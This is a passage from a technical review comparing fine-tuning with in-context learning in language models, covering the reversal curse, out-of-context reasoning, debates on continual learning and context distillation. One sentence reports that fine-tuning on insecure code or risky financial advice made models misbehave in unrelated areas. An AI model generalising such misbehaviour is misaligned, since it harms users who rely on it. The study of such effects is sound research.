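If this is right, a model should learn the reverse when training makes it predict the name. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with training methods that hide some words in a sentence and have the model restore them. The sentences still had the name first, but when the name was hidden, the model had to work it out from the description. On the celebrity data, this raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 45% in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and to 86% in BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. When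 the researchers hid only words other than the name, accuracy was 0%.

They then looked for a single representation of each fact that served both directions in the successful models, and found little sign of one. A model's activations when it answered the forward question were far from its activations when it answered the reverse. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish a fact paired with its own reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored a second entry for the reverse direction, although the test could have missed a nonlinear link between the two.

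Ordinary text gives much useful information in both orders, which hides the reversal curse, but rare facts may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that this is why the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They propose training on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact.

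### The same facts in training and in the prompt

Reversal is only one kind of inference. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of learning on several kinds in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on documents containing invented facts or put all the documents in its prompt. Where the set was very large and repetitive, they put only an eighth of it in the prompt. They then measured which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

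They used four sets of facts:

- **Celebrities.** These came from Berglund and colleagues' data, with the name first in training and the description first in the test.
- **Comparisons.** A hundred statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" each appeared in ten training examples. The model had to choose between the correct reversal and its opposite.
- **Syllogisms.** Each of 69 examples gave two premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model had to find the conclusion, in this case that all troff are yomp.
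- **A world of categories.** The largest set described 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, in 2,200 short articles. The structure came from the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony".

On the celebrities, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect with the documents in its prompt but near zero after fine-tuning, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description. Its score therefore reflects a bias towards the wrong names as well as a failure to infer the right one.

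In-context learning also beat fine-tuning on the comparisons, but by less, perhaps partly because of the nonsense words. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, in-context accuracy on that dataset also dropped a lot. On the syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance but much worse than in-context learning. Some syllogisms are easy to complete by association. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may find "All X include Z" likely just because the words go together. That shortcut gives wrong answers for most other forms, for instance when "some" replaces "all".

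The world of categories allowed four tests. The easiest used reworded training facts, and the others used reversals, syllogisms and held-out categories. For a held-out category, training gave only its parent. If the only fact about gruds was that they are abmes, the model had to infer everything else about gruds from the facts about abmes. In-context learning was better overall, but the gap was smaller than on the celebrities, and held-out categories were hard whether the facts were in the prompt or in the weights.

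Fine-tuning even produced some correct reversals here, perhaps because a connected set of facts often supports a conclusion in more than one way. A model that has to reverse "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which it can use to connect eagles with birds. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by training small transformers from scratch on two versions of such data. The models did fairly well on reversals when associations of this kind helped to identify the answer. Performance dropped in the other version, where the wrong answers came from the same part of the hierarchy as the right one and so shared most of its associations.

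They also built a task in which a model demonstrably had all the knowledge it needed. Each of 4,096 invented codebooks translated forty symbols into other symbols, and the model learned to recite the codebooks and to encode messages with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the list of definitions but never in an encoded message. The model could recite the definitions of these symbols, and it could encode them when the codebook was in the prompt. Without the codebook in the prompt, it almost always failed to encode them. It remembered the definitions and knew how to use them, but it could not combine the two from its weights alone.

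### Adding inferences to the training data

Models draw these conclusions well from a prompt, so Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw them before fine-tuning. They used a local prompt to get rewordings and reversals of a single sentence, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". They used a global prompt, which contained the entire training set followed by one document, to get the model to infer what followed from that document together with the others. They then fine-tuned on the original documents and the model's output combined.

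This brought fine-tuning close to in-context learning on the celebrity test, and on many of the other tests fine-tuning now did better than in-context learning. The added sentences all came from in-context learning and contain no new information, but they state conclusions the model would otherwise have to derive, so it only has to recall them.

Recalling facts from training can work better than reading them in the prompt. A model that answers from the prompt has to find the relevant facts among thousands of sentences and combine them as it answers, and Lampinen and colleagues found that long prompts caused interference. When the model generates the extra training data, it can work on one document at a time and write out a long chain of inferences. Fine-tuning may also make the nonsense words more familiar. However, the developer has to generate the data and train on it before knowing which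 conclusions anyone will ask about.

The method also worked better when the researchers split training documents into single sentences. They suggest that if a document states a fact and then rewords it, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the error and the update are small. When the two statements are in separate training examples, the model has to produce each from its weights and learns more from both.

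Another remedy is to put the relevant document back into the prompt without changing the weights. In the *Latent learning* experiments, this solved most of the codebook and simple reversal problems. However, the researchers supplied the relevant document themselves, along with some irrelevant ones, whereas a deployed system would have to find it.

### Where fine-tuning does as well or better

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, artificial languages in which a grammar determines which strings of symbols are correct. The models received no instructions, only up to 1,024 correct strings, either as fine-tuning data or, as far as the context window allowed, in the prompt.

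To test a model, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to new correct strings and to strings with a single error. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random correct string above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. This score is a fairer measure than the raw probabilities, which differ between models and prompts for reasons unrelated to grammar.

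Fine-tuning on 512 examples brought every model's score above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more: with up to 32 examples, which fit in every model's context window, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral models. Given the same number of examples, most models scored higher with fine-tuning, and the gap grew as examples were added, although in-context learning came close in a few models. In-context learning also depended more on which symbols the language used, even when the grammar was the same. It did worst with tokens that the model had hardly ever seen in pretraining.

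Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on related languages, made by changing one to five rules of the grammar. Neither method had an advantage. Both did well on the language with one changed rule and badly on the rest.

These findings are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues because the two teams tested different things. New strings from the same grammar are more of what the model trained on, and fine-tuning handles them very well. The test with changed grammars doesn't require deduction either, because the training strings don't imply the new rules. In contrast, "Glon are less dangerous than femp" follows from a sentence in Lampinen and colleagues' training data, and the hard part is making that inference. Their preliminary experiments on procedures fit this reading. The researchers taught Gemini an invented rule for transforming mathematical expressions. In-context learning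 worked better with few examples, but fine-tuning improved with more examples while in-context learning hardly did.

Two methods can also be equally accurate and still learn different things. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a simple classification task. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a straight line divided the grid of possible inputs into two classes, labelled "Baz" and "Rud". Llama 3 8B got the same examples in the same order, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. Its accuracy on the whole grid rose at similar speeds with both methods.

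The model made different kinds of mistakes with the examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning. With the examples in the prompt, it tended to give the same label to inputs that shared a number with an example, which produced horizontal and vertical stripes on the grid. It also tended towards a boundary along the diagonal, as if the task were to say which of the two numbers is larger. Its boundary was too steep when the true boundary was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true boundary was at 60 degrees. Fine-tuned models did best at the same angles, but they were less biased towards the diagonal.

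The order of the examples could also mislead the model. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated between "Baz" and "Rud", the model continued the alternation and ignored the numbers, so it gave every new input the same label, including inputs to which the prompt had given the other label.

Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's activations for different inputs. In the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations collapsed into two groups, one for each label, and lost much of the other information about the inputs. With in-context learning, the activations were more varied in every layer. The collapse was milder when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. They suggest that losing this information may explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises less well, but their evidence is correlational. Nobody has yet shown that preventing the collapse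 improves inference from learned facts.

### Inference from facts that were never in the prompt

Despite the reversal curse, models can draw some conclusions from facts they learned in training. Researchers have found many examples of this out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from training that are absent from the prompt.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on text about an invented chatbot called Pangolin, which speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had seen only descriptions of this behaviour. *Taken out of context* (2023) includes a harder version that required two steps. Some documents described what Pangolin does, others stated that a company called Latent had released it, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's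 assistant. The best model performed the right task 9% of the time across all the tasks, but with one particular prompt GPT-3 models replied in German in most cases.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found more impressive inferences. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". No single distance identified the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it. After thousands of examples, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and describe what people commonly ate there, all without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained on single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes define the function and compute its inverse.

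Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on all these tasks, but the comparison favored it. The prompts held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant to a single question. The researchers also did not let the model reason in writing about the examples in its prompt, and they chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning. Going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference, so more examples might not have helped GPT-3.5 much. GPT-4 learned better from the prompt than GPT-3.5 did in preliminary tests.

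A model can work out that City 50337 is Paris but not who directed a film, probably because gradient training rewards the first inference and not the second. Pretraining has already stored a lot about Paris in the model, including roughly how far it is from other cities. If the model learns to treat "City 50337" as another name for Paris, its predictions improve on thousands of training examples at once. The question about French food then starts from the same name as those examples did. In the film case, predicting "Daphne Barrington" from the description would not have lowered the training loss at all.

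Association may explain some of the other successes. Lampinen and colleagues point out in *Latent learning* that "Latent", "Pangolin" and "German" could be linked strongly enough in the weights for one to bring up the next, without anything like a deduction. They also note that success rates in such studies are usually low. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024), models struggled to combine learned facts even when the training text put the relevant facts next to each other, but they made the same inferences easily when the facts were in the prompt.

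Fine-tuning can also spread much further than its data would justify. Models fine-tuned to choose risky options described themselves as risky. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training on insecure code or risky financial advice has made models misbehave in many unrelated areas, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were living in that century. These results show that a trait may spread to new situations much more readily than a fact becomes available to new questions.

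### Letting the model think before it answers

A model can also reason in writing before it answers, which lets it copy facts from its weights into its context. The toy model with one weight per pair shows why this might help. Training on "A → B" and "B → C" strengthens those two links but not "A → C". But if the model first writes "B", it can reach "C" through the two links it has learned. Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for their simplified transformers.

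In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts from smaller versions of the world of categories. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, which taught the model to recall and combine relevant facts in a long written chain of thought. On syllogisms, the trained model did about as well using only what it had learned in training as a model with all the documents in its prompt.

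The skill carried over to a second invented world. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model on facts about that world but had given it no practice in reasoning about them, and it performed about as well there as on the first. The earlier remedy, adding inferences to the training data for the first world, did not improve performance on the second, so a developer using it would have to repeat the work for every new set of facts.

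Reversals remained difficult when the model couldn't work out the answer from other facts. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the fine-tuned model without written reasoning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model did better, but was still far behind in-context learning. When asked which free-diver swam with the Kraken, for example, it answered correctly by listing one celebrity after another, recalling each description in the trained direction and checking whether it matched. The researchers had trained the model to produce random names from the list to help this method work. The search is practical for 120 names but would be hopeless for millions, and it fails if the right name never comes up or the model recalls a description incorrectly.

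### What a matched comparison controls for

Most of these studies give both methods the same data, which rules out the simplest explanation for a difference in results, that one method had more information. The methods still differ in other ways, and these do not all favour the same method.

Fine-tuned models usually see the material more times than models that read it in a prompt. In Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments, the fine-tuned model processed between 1,600 and 16,000 training examples, counting repeats, while the in-context version read its documents once for each question. So more exposure can't explain why in-context learning was better at reversals. It may explain part of fine-tuning's lead in the formal languages, where Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes over the data and chose the best number for each model. They also tried repeating examples in the prompt, but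 that made the results worse.

Computation is harder to equalise because the two methods use it at different times. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once, and afterwards each question takes little. In-context learning needs no training, but the system has to process or store the whole set of documents to answer a question. More importantly, a model with the documents in its prompt can search them for what the question requires, whereas fine-tuning determines what is stored before any question arrives. Letting the fine-tuned model write out its reasoning gives it some of that extra computation when it answers, and this largely closed the gap on syllogisms but not on pure reversals. Part of the original gap therefore came from when the model does its computation, while the rest seems to come from how training stores the facts.

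Which method does better can depend on the model. With a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, in-context learning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 7B learned better from its prompt than the newer and slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning results also depend on settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and a poor choice can make the method look worse than it is. None of the direct comparisons covers the strongest models of late 2026.

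Researchers often describe the remaining difference as one of inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to generalize beyond its examples. Ghosh and colleagues measured this by checking whether the same strings were easy or hard for a model to learn through fine-tuning and in context. The results matched fairly well when there were few examples, but the match tended to weaken as the number of examples grew. Such measurements can't identify the cause of the behaviour they describe.

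The evidence suggests that fine-tuning on next-token prediction ties a fact closely to the direction and kind of question in which it appeared, whereas a model can use the same fact more freely when it is in the prompt. Hiding the names during training was enough to change how closely the fact was tied, so this is not a fixed property of weights. Having a context window is also not enough for a model to use its prompt this freely. In the *Latent learning* experiments, the researchers trained some models with relevant documents in the prompt but left out the training texts that stated a relation in both directions. These models scored only about 12% on new reversals, even when the prompt contained the answer.

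## How much a model with fixed weights can come to know

A model reasons more freely with facts in its prompt than with facts it learned in training, but it loses the facts in its prompt once they are removed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that over months or years of work, a model could learn far less from its prompt than a person could learn in the same time. He was responding to people who hope that longer context windows or better notes will give models continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after deployment without losing what they learned before.

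### The argument that fixed weights set a ceiling

Byrnes takes his idea of learning from systems such as AlphaZero, a 2017 program that started with random weights and became an expert at chess and Go by playing against itself. An update rule kept changing its weights, and later learning built on earlier learning. Byrnes thinks people learn a new career in broadly the same way, and that they gain new concepts as well as new information. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

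1. Open-ended learning builds new knowledge by changing a system's parameters over millions of steps.
2. A language model with frozen weights has only its activations to work with.
3. Activations computed with fixed weights cannot reproduce what a large learning algorithm does to its own weights over such a long run.
4. So training a model to imitate learners does not make it a learner of this kind.

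Byrnes's main example is a deep Q network, an early kind of program that learned Atari games by trial and error. He imagines training a transformer to predict the program's moves as the program improves from random play to expertise, then freezing the transformer's weights and letting it play ten million more moves. He expects that it would never play much better than the program's best play in the training data, even if its context window could hold every move.

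The reason is that training can only find what a transformer can compute. Solomonoff induction would eventually find the Q network's own algorithm, including its update rule, but it is an idealised prediction method that considers every possible program, and no real computer could run it. Training a transformer only finds the best available weights, which would have to simulate a different network and all its updates in activations alone. Byrnes accepts that a forward pass can imitate a few steps of gradient descent, and that future models might match what human experts achieve in a minute. He doesn't think this extends to what experts achieve over years.

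Byrnes's conclusion is limited to models with fixed weights. He does not claim that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence. He would count a system that gathers new data and trains itself on them as a real continual learner, because its weights change. He treats how well such a system would work as a separate question, though he doubts that a closed group of models could get useful new concepts into their own weights. He also accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle carry out another algorithm's learning, but thinks training would never find such a solution in practice.

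### A textbook, a sealed data centre and GPT-2

Byrnes supports the argument with three thought experiments. In one, someone puts a textbook of an entirely unknown science into a model's prompt. Byrnes thinks the model could not understand the science, criticise it or build on it.

Byrnes also describes a version that researchers could run. They would train a model on text with everything about linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail because the concepts depend on one another. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors, and the explanation of matrices uses other unfamiliar terms.

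Nobody has published this experiment, as far as Byrnes knows, and the nearest evidence is mixed. When Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate Kalamang from a grammar book, nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences, not the explanations. This fits his view that a prompt is a poor way to teach a system of ideas. But Gemini 1.5 Flash could draw many correct conclusions about Lampinen and colleagues' invented world of categories. It may have recognised familiar relations under the nonsense names, though, and linear algebra would be a harder test.

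In the second thought experiment, a group of brilliant people spend the equivalent of 100 years sealed in a data centre, with a virtual world to live in. They would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks that language models with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows. The claim about people is plausible, but the claim about models only extends his conclusion to a longer period, so it adds little evidence. The experiment also differs from practice, where developers release a new model every few months, and its training data can include what people and earlier models have discovered since the last one.

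Finally, Byrnes says that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. This is hard to dispute, but GPT-2 was also bad at learning from its context, an ability that improves with training. The example shows that the weights limit how much a model can get from a prompt, but not what that limit is for a model with GPT-5's weights.

### Agents that learn from reward in their context

One line of research seems to contradict Byrnes directly. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers to imitate other programs as those programs learned. They reported that the transformers could then learn new tasks with fixed weights.

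One of their tasks, Dark Room, takes place on a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent knows only its own position, has 20 steps per episode, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal. The method works as follows:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns to find the goal in many different rooms, and the researchers save its whole history in each, from clumsy early play to skilled late play.
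2. A transformer trains on stretches of these histories that span several episodes, predicting each next action. Because play improves along the way, predicting well means predicting slightly better actions than those in the context.
3. The researchers freeze the transformer and put it in a room with a new goal. Its own moves and rewards fill its context.

The frozen transformer got better at reaching the goal over successive episodes and needed less experience than the original algorithm. It learned well only when its context covered two to four episodes. A transformer trained the same way on expert play alone mostly failed to improve. A harder version, with an invisible key and an invisible door, had 6,561 possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 of them were in the training data, but the method still came close to the best possible score.

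*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. The tasks within each family are nearly identical, and a single success reveals where the goal is. The transformer could do well in Dark Room by following the rule "if an earlier episode ended in a reward, go to where it ended; otherwise wander about". According to the post, expert play was poor training data because experts always reach the goal, so a transformer that sees only their histories never learns to react to a missing reward. The post's author would be more impressed if an agent trained on Dark Room could learn in context to do something different, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

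Byrnes shares these doubts. He distinguishes between learning a task from a teacher and learning from the teacher how to learn. To test for the second, he suggests cutting off the training histories before the teacher has finished improving. A student that has really acquired the learning algorithm should keep improving past the point where the histories stop. Laskin and colleagues' transformers learned faster than their teachers, the original algorithms, but eventually scored slightly lower.

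The experiment shows that fixed weights can hold a rule for improving through trial and error, at least within a narrow family of tasks. This refutes the claim that imitating a learner never produces any learning, but not Byrnes's claim about long runs, because two to four episodes of 20 steps are far short of millions of updates.

Later work has tried to make the runs longer. Attention takes a lot of compute when the history is long, and Beaussant and Mounsif write in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) that this had limited earlier experiments to simple environments and short tasks. They replaced the transformer with a model that compresses the history into a state. Byrnes objects that in their learning curves, the student never does better than the play in its context. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*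 (2026) keeps a transformer but repeatedly compresses old context into a fixed amount of memory, and generally matches or beats the original method with much shorter contexts.

A longer history can also mislead an agent. If the goal in Dark Room moves, every success in that history points to the wrong place. In their survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) argue that an agent with fixed weights therefore has to judge which parts of its context still apply. Most tests measure how well an agent does on new tasks, or whether longer prompts help on average. Neither measure shows whether the agent can recover when the world changes, as anyone who works in one job for years regularly has to.

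### Writing things down

A model that writes can also save what it has learned as text, in its context or in a file, and read it later. This weakens Byrnes's second premise, because the model can draw on more than the activations of a single forward pass. Coding agents already save information this way in files of standing instructions and documentation, and chat products do so with memory features.

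Byrnes replies that notes help only a reader who already understands them. He imagines Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, who has a database of 1,000 textbooks and must invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog looks up a rule about eye safety and finds that he doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a beam diameter is. He would need years of study, which would change his brain, before he could use the database.

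Critics answer that a model can write explanations for itself. The disagreement is about how many steps of thought can follow one another. Within a forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. Suppose each of four concepts takes ten layers to work out once the previous one is in place. The fourth concept then needs 40 layers, so a model with 32 can't reach it in one pass. But if the model first writes down a good account of the second concept, the next forward pass can start from those words. With enough writing, the number of successive steps has no fixed limit.

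Byrnes is not persuaded, arguing that the textbook in the prompt already contains good explanations and that the model's own notes are just more text, which each new forward pass has to make sense of "with fresh eyes". This overstates how much the model starts over. The key-value cache preserves the results of reading the textbook, and a later token's upper layers can look up what the model worked out about an earlier passage. But the cache entries in each layer reflect only the processing done in the layers below it. To pass a longer chain of thought back to the early layers, the model has to put it into words, one token at a time. So it is still unclear whether words can convey a new set of concepts well enough for a model to build on them.

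Notes do work well within a single long task. In *You don't need long context*, Nvidia's Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tasks in programming, research and tool use. Whenever the context reached a set length, the model had to summarise its progress, and a new context started with only the task and the summary. Accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points compared with keeping the full history. In the most extreme version, where the model rewrote its summary after every action, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, against 84.4% with its full history. The median task never needed a context of more than about 8,000 tokens.

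Summaries lose information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and must later report one of them. A summary of fixed length must eventually drop some results, but a complete log that the agent can search would solve this. Reading a selection can also work as well as reading everything. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026), a filtered 5% of a user's past conversations was as useful as the full history.

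These studies show that models can keep track of a task through text, but they don't test whether a model becomes more expert from one task to the next, because each task in Belcak and colleagues' experiments starts without notes from the others. Simple arithmetic suggests there would be room for such notes. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it moves the details into files and adds only 1,000 tokens a day to the window, it has 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a new model that can use the notes. Storage is therefore a smaller problem than writing notes that contain what an expert has learned, much of which people find hard to put into words.

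### Models trained by reinforcement

A conclusion about imitation may not apply to current models, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks most of their abilities still come from imitation, but he also makes a stronger claim that covers reinforcement learning. If fixed weights can't reproduce a long run of learning, it doesn't matter how the developer found them.

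The stronger claim makes the argument about transformers rather than imitation. Some of Byrnes's readers prefer this version, since a forward pass has a fixed number of layers however the model was trained. The claim also makes writing more important, because reinforcement learning can improve how a model writes for itself. A developer could have one copy of a model do a task and write notes, give the notes to a fresh copy, and reward the model according to how well the fresh copy does on further tasks. Including some unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore the notes. Training on longer tasks also rewards a model for learning something early that it needs later.

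Whether this would lead to new concepts is unknown. The experiments with planted codes showed that reinforcement learning is very slow to teach a model anything it never produces by itself. Training could make helpful explanations more frequent if the model already writes them sometimes, but otherwise there would be nothing to reinforce.

*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* trains networks to develop their own method of continual learning, using an objective that rewards good performance on both old and new tasks. It reports that this overcomes the forgetting of old tasks within a context. The result counts against the idea that training can never produce a continual learner. But the networks are self-referential, meaning they learn a rule for changing their own weights as they run, so they belong to the class of systems that Byrnes does not rule out.

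The two sides also disagree about what a model does during a long task. When a person spends eight hours fixing an unfamiliar program, we would normally say that they learned how it works. Byrnes says that a model that has read billions of lines of code can do the same job without learning anything, by combining things it already knows. He may be right, but ordinary work can't settle whether his view, or the similar view of Bonial and colleagues, is true. The linear algebra experiment would be a better test, because training would have supplied none of the relevant concepts.

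### Whether longer contexts would be enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that models may not need continual learning. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said in-context learning is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He added, "A million tokens is a lot. That can be days of human learning."

Amodei thought that broad knowledge from pretraining and reinforcement learning, together with in-context learning, "may just be enough" for what he called a country of geniuses in a data center. He said he wasn't sure, and that Anthropic was also working on continual learning. He thought there was a good chance of solving that within a year or two. One idea was to make contexts longer, which he described as an engineering problem. His example was programming, where a new employee may take six months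 to learn a code base that a model reads into its context.

Patel objected that few other jobs have everything written down. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he had found no way to teach this to a model. For such work, the record of what happened may be very long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated its length by assuming that a model receives two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each, which makes 500 tokens a second. For text alone, it assumed that a person reads and thinks the equivalent of about 100,000 tokens a day. The table applies both rates to three context lengths.

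| Context length | Screenshots of computer work | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | At most half an hour | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | About six hours | 100 days |
| 10 billion tokens | About eight months | More than 270 years |

The eight-month figure assumes work around the clock. For someone who works eight hours a day, 10 billion tokens would cover nearly 700 working days. The choice of format matters far more than a tenfold increase in context length. A few tens of millions of tokens could hold a year of experience if text captures what an employee learns, but if a visual record is needed, current context windows hold less than a morning.

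When Gemini 2.5 Pro was a current model, Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing by a factor of 30 each year. The windows of widely used models have not kept up that pace. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a window of a million tokens, and in November 2026 Belcak and colleagues listed 1 million for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 200,000 to 262,000 for several other models. EconoTimes (2026) reports that a cloud provider's catalogue also lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available. Longer windows are possible but expensive. According to Epoch AI, Google built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but did not release it because of the cost. Belcak and colleagues calculate that generating text with a 256,000-token window costs 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token window. Some companies are trying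 to lower the cost. Dotson (2026) reported on the technology news site SiliconANGLE that Subquadratic's new model, Savant, is meant to make very long contexts cheap.

Models also don't use all of the window equally well. *Periscope* (2026) cites a 2025 test of 13 models with advertised windows of 128,000 tokens. The models had to find a fact that shared few words with the question, and at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them were less than half as accurate as they were on short texts. Newer models are probably better, but the problem remains. Belcak and colleagues found that searching a long document for relevant parts was almost always at least as accurate as reading the whole document, and sometimes more accurate by 30 points or more. Products may also offer less than the model can take. In *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, Simons (2026) describes complaints that Gemini's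 chat app forgets things well before the million tokens Google advertises.

Amodei attributes such losses to training on shorter contexts than the model later has to handle. If he is right, better training would fix them. Byrnes's objection would remain, because it applies even if the window holds everything and the model can find anything in it. Amodei's claim is mainly about useful work, and most jobs don't require inventing a new science. Both could be right if broad knowledge and a good record of the job are enough for most work but not for a century of independent research.

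### New mathematics from a prompt

Research mathematics is a better test of Byrnes's claim than most jobs, because it produces knowledge that was not in the training data. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Models with fixed weights can therefore discover things that nobody knew.

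Byrnes's argument allows for this, since he thinks models are good at combining concepts from their training. In the discussion of his post, he said that mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not yet produced useful new conceptual frameworks. The October results make it harder to treat combining concepts as a minor ability, because models can evidently use it to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve. A count of solved problems doesn't show how many solutions introduced an idea that other mathematicians will use.

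The results also don't test whether a model can keep building on its own earlier work, as mathematicians do for years. A model that receives each problem in a separate prompt starts the last one with the same weights as the first, and without anything it worked out in between. To test accumulation, researchers could give a model several hundred problems in which the later ones depend on concepts developed in the earlier ones, and let it keep any notes it writes. At intervals, they would compare it with a fresh copy that has no notes, and with another that has the notes but did not write them. If the advantage of having the notes kept growing, Byrnes would probably be wrong about what text can convey. If it levelled off while there was still room in the context, that would be good evidence of a limit to what a model can accumulate this way.

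## Methods that turn a prompt into a weight change

Notes and memory files do not change a model's weights. Other systems move the content of a prompt into the weights, so that the model can use it after the text is removed from the context. These systems are a good test of the distinction between gradient training and in-context learning because they separate features that normally occur together. For each system, we can ask again what changes, what computes the change, how long it lasts and which later inputs it affects.

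### Training a model to match itself

Context distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. They start with the same weights, but only the teacher has a document in its prompt. Both predict the answer to the same question, and gradient training changes the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

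Suppose the student gives "cooled" a probability of 0.5, and the teacher, with the sentence about Zorvathine in its prompt, gives it 0.9. The update rule from the toy example still applies, with a target of 0.9 instead of 1. The gradient for "cooled" is (0.5 − 0.9) × 1 = −0.4, so with a learning rate of 1 the two weights become 0.4 and −0.4, and the student's probability rises to 0.69. The updates stop once it reaches 0.9. Where the document doesn't affect a prediction, the teacher's and student's probabilities already match, so the gradient is zero. Ordinary training on the document would push every token towards a probability of 1, including tokens that reflect quirks of style unrelated to the new fact.

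That probably explains why distillation does less damage. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) traces the method to 2021, when Askell and colleagues used it to train a fixed set of principles into a model. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal's version works on raw documents and needs no questions. The teacher predicts a sentence after reading everything before it, and the student predicts the same sentence without the preceding text. Ordinary fine-tuning on new documents lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's instruction-following score by nearly 15 points and its mathematics score by more than 25. Distillation lowered both by less than 5, and the model also learned more of the new material. The skills that developers had improved most after pretraining lost the most under ordinary fine-tuning (a correlation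 of about 0.9).

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, changed who writes the answer. The student writes it, and the teacher, which has a worked example or a source text in its prompt, supplies the target probabilities for each token. The model therefore trains on its own output, as it does in reinforcement learning, but needs no reward. They tested this with Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, which the model could not have seen in pretraining:

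| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

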